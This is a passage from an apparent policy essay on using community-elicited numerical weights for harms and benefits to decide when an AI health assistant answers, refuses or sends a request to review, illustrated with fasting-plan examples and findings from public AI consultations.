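Suppose 90 percent of participants are in group A and 98 percent of them agree with a statement, while only half of group B does. About 93 percent of all participants agree, but the statement scores 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.49, which is below the cut-off of about 0.72, so the researchers would leave it out. Even a very small group can therefore block a principle, though it would barely affect an average over all participants. The researchers chose the cut-off to keep as many ideas from the public as there were in Anthropic's existing list of principles, which contained 95 separate ideas, so that they could compare the two lists.

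Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well at language, mathematics, helpfulness, and harmlessness. It tended to reframe contentious topics positively instead of refusing to discuss them. They had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, so these differences show that the public's input changed the model, but not that the model does what the public wanted.

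Huang and colleagues also merged statements that expressed the same idea, because an idea that appeared several times would have counted for more. The splitting problem can therefore arise even when participants aren't asked for numbers. Using principles doesn't avoid tradeoffs either. Two of the statements participants saw at the start were that the AI should protect free speech even when content might be harmful, and that it should not say racist or sexist things. A list containing both would leave the training process to determine how to trade one off against the other.

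Another method is to ask people which values should guide an answer. *What are human values* (2024) tried this with 500 Americans on three divisive prompts, including a request for advice about abortion. Of the participants, 89 percent felt well represented, but the process produced a map of which values people consider wiser rather than numerical tradeoff rates.

OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and a model ranked the same answers by applying the document. The two rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. In response, OpenAI adopted some proposed changes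 to the document, deferred others and rejected the rest. It reports no test of whether the changes affected its models' behavior. It also acknowledges that participants judged each case separately and did not weigh one principle against another.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) later published numerical ratings from the same consultation. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid) to 10 (do this). For an answer about the economics of universal basic income, for example, one criterion was that it should cite real trials. These numbers are closer to weights than anything in the other consultations, but they are ratings of importance. Nobody specified how much evidence a user would gain or what the answer would lose in return, so the ratings have the same weakness as saying that health matters more than money.

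### Which decisions uncertain weights can settle

Suppose a community has given a health assistant the weights from the earlier fasting example: 1 for a day of headache, 400 for a hospital stay and −2 for a wanted weight loss. Asking again or asking differently could easily halve or double the last two weights, so the designer uses ranges of 200 to 800 for the hospital stay and −4 to −1 for the weight loss. The factor of two is an assumption, though a moderate one given the framing effects that researchers have found.

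Three people ask for fasting plans. As before, each plan's expected outcomes are for a thousand people who follow it. The score is

H = headaches + h · (hospital stays) − b · (weight losses)

where h is the weight of a hospital stay and b is the size of the benefit. The score rises with h and falls with b, so its highest value comes from the highest h with the lowest b, and its lowest value from the reverse. The designer needs to check only those two combinations.

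| Plan | Headaches | Hospital stays | Weight losses | Lowest score | Score at 400 and 2 | Highest score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight fast | 200 | 0.1 | 300 | −980 | −360 | −20 | Always answer |
| Five-day fast | 800 | 2 | 500 | −800 | 600 | 1,900 | Depends on the weights |
| Three-week fast | 1,000 | 20 | 700 | 2,200 | 7,600 | 16,300 | Always refuse |

The community's weights are imprecise, but they are enough to settle two of the three requests, though not the one for a five-day fasting plan. If every combination within the ranges is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the assistant would provide that plan for about 16 percent of the combinations and refuse for the rest.

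The share of decisions that can flip within the weights' ranges is a more useful measure of quality than the width of the ranges. In a general health assistant, perhaps 20 of every 1,000 fasting requests are like the five-day fast, so the uncertainty affects 2 percent of decisions. On a forum for people who fast often, it might be 500 of every 1,000. The same weights and ranges are therefore good enough for the health assistant but not for the forum.

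The designer can also use the share of flips to judge whether more surveying is worth the money. Suppose the designer spends heavily on asking the questions in several formats and narrows both ranges from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.4. The lowest score for the five-day fast rises from −800 to about −29, which leaves the decision open. A further, smaller narrowing to a factor of 1.3 raises the lowest score to 115 and settles the decision: the assistant should refuse. The designer could not see this difference from the width of the ranges alone.

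Counting flips has two weaknesses. It treats all flips alike, though some matter much more than others. If the assistant gives out the five-day plan and the true score is 1,900, the mistake is as bad as 1,900 days of headache, whereas wrongly refusing is as bad as 800 days at most. The designer should therefore report the largest possible loss along with the share of flips. Counting flips also assumes that the predicted outcomes are correct. If the overnight fast sends three people in 10,000 to hospital instead of one, its highest score rises from −20 to 140, and a decision that had looked fixed could flip.

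### When rough weights are good enough

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that the exact weights in a linear model often matter little. He found that models that gave equal weight to every predictor, after putting them on a common scale, often predicted outcomes such as students' grades about as well as models with carefully fitted weights, and better than experts did. It mattered more to choose the right predictors and to know whether each should raise or lower the prediction.

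The mathematics explains much of this. If n attributes have the same spread and are uncorrelated, the correlation between a weighted score and an equally weighted one is

r = Σwᵢ / √(n · Σwᵢ²)

With two attributes, r is 0.95 if one deserves twice the weight of the other, 0.86 if it deserves four times the weight, and still 0.74 if it deserves twenty times the weight.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig and colleagues compared two ways of scoring answers. One added up about 15 criteria per prompt, weighted by people's ratings, and the other counted how many of about four criteria an answer met. The first matched the crowd's ordering of a pair of answers 75 percent of the time and the second 76 percent. The researchers used the ratings to choose the four criteria, but once they had that short list, ignoring how strongly people felt about each item did not reduce agreement with the crowd.

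This is encouraging for community weights, but Dawes's predictors mostly pointed in the same direction, as good grades and good test scores do. In a harm score, harms and benefits count in opposite directions, and both grow with the number of people who follow an answer. If the two terms have a correlation of −0.8 once the benefit is given a minus sign, and one should have four times the weight of the other, r falls from 0.86 to 0.49. The exchange rate between harms and benefits therefore needs to be set more carefully than the rates among harms that tend to occur together.

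Two scoring rules can be highly correlated and still disagree on many requests near the threshold. If scores follow a bell curve centred on the threshold, rules with a correlation of 0.95 disagree on about 10 percent of requests. Hitzig and colleagues similarly found that people split almost evenly between two answers with similar scores, and that their choices were more predictable when the scores were far apart.

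Rare, grave harms are the other exception. Suppose one request in 10,000 could help someone cause many deaths. A score that gives deaths no weight would make the right decision on the other 9,999, so neither its correlation with the correct score nor its share of flipped decisions would reveal the problem. A designer has to test such requests separately.

### Rules for using elicited weights

The evidence suggests several rules for a designer who wants to use a community's weights anyway. Survey researchers and AI companies have partly tried some of these rules, but nobody seems to have applied them together to weights for AI harms.

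The designer should publish each weight as a range, and say whom the survey asked and how. This recommendation is inferred from the instability of people's answers, and AI developers have not yet tried it. A filter can't run on a range, and a deployer could pick whichever end suits its business, so the designer can fix a rule for the working value in advance, such as the median across survey formats. The range would then be used only to identify requests that the weights leave undecided.

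Repeating some questions is well tested in ordinary surveys, but it takes up respondents' time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which would require at least 190 questions each if repeats made up 8 percent of the total. That may suit paid raters, but a community survey can use far fewer repeats. If 1,000 people each answer one repeated question and 75 percent give the same answer both times, the margin of error on that percentage is under three points. This is enough to correct the community's average, though not to judge any individual.

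Varying the wording need not lengthen the survey either, because the designer can randomly give each quarter of the sample a different format and compare the four medians. IDinsight similarly compared several methods in Kenya, but the public consultations on AI have not done so. Announcing the formats and the way of combining them before the survey, and then publishing all four medians, would guard against the designer choosing whichever result they prefer.

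Companies already use safety floors, which no community setting can lower. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt the public's suggestions for rules higher in its hierarchy, especially those that apply to its whole platform. For grave harms, a floor should limit their probability, whatever the benefits. For example, a system might refuse any request whose answer has more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a death. SafetyAnalyst's likelihood labels are too coarse to apply this limit. For harms to people outside the community, a minimum weight is enough. A community could give losses from phishing more weight than the wider public does, but not less.

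Someone other than the community sets the floor, and the limit of one in a million is as arbitrary as any weight. But a floor covers only a few kinds of harm, so people can debate each one openly, and a risk just below the limit still counts against the answer in the score. The minimum weights for outsiders could come from a survey that includes likely victims. This suggestion is an inference, and the survey would face all the difficulties of eliciting weights.

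Requests that the weights leave undecided should go to review. OpenAI's two-stage checking is similar, although it selects content by subject, not by how close the decision is. If 2 percent of a million daily requests were undecided, reviewers would face 20,000 cases a day, too many to judge individually. They would have to rule on kinds of request, such as all requests about five-day fasts, and the assistant would need a cautious default until they did.

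Reviewers might also substitute their own values for the community's. A panel drawn from the community could reduce this risk, and its rulings would improve the weights. If the panel accepts the five-day plan, then 500b must be at least 800 + 2h. Within the original ranges, this is possible only if b is at least 2.4 and h is at most 600, so one ruling narrows both ranges. The panel will sometimes make mistakes, so the designer should ask it about important cases more than once.

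Weights also need a collection date and a scheduled time for the next survey, since the exchange rate between deaths and lasting illnesses in Flanders moved by more than a third in four months. OpenAI already updates its written policy, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as an evolving document with a process for changing individual parts after deployment and feedback. Repeated surveys of weights could change the policy because of noise, or let an organiser keep asking until the answer is convenient. To limit both risks, the designer can announce the schedule in advance and randomly split each survey's sample in half. The old weights should stay if replacing them with the new ones changes no more decisions than switching between the weights from the two halves.

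### Misuse and false precision

Li and colleagues warn that people could steer adjustable systems like SafetyAnalyst toward harmful or biased preferences. Zhang and colleagues propose that only authorised people, such as a company's safety experts, should submit a config, and that the model's provider should review it and change it if necessary. Ordinary users would get a model with the approved config already set. This protects against malicious users but not careless providers, and it no longer works once someone can download the adjustable model.

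The three forms differ in how much damage a bad setting can do. MOSAIC's tokens add refusals to a model that already refuses dangerous requests, so switching them all off only restores the original model. However, someone with access to the model could probably train tokens that weaken its refusals. A safety config can permit things that the original model would refuse. SafetyAnalyst's weights can be set as low as zero.

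Numerical weights also make a harmful change easy to overlook. If someone lowers the weight of a hospital stay from 400 to 90, the score for the five-day fast falls from 600 to −20, and the assistant starts giving out a plan that sends two people in a thousand to hospital. The change may still look like a technical correction. Anyone who changes a weight should have to publish the decisions that change with it, because a community can judge those decisions far more easily than the weight itself.

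People may also trust a score of 600 more than an equally uncertain written rule, because the number looks exact. Rounding, as GiveWell did when it set both of its weights to 100, helps a little. But with numbers, a designer can calculate how far a weight would have to move before a decision changed, which is impossible with a phrase like "significant harm".

The community could also publish written rules based on the weights instead of the weights themselves, such as answering requests about overnight fasts, refusing those about three-week fasts, and sending those about five-day fasts to review. These rules would be easier to read and challenge than a table of weights, and less likely to be mistaken for precise measurements. The designer would then depend on the model following written rules, and would have to check that deleting a rule changes what the system does.
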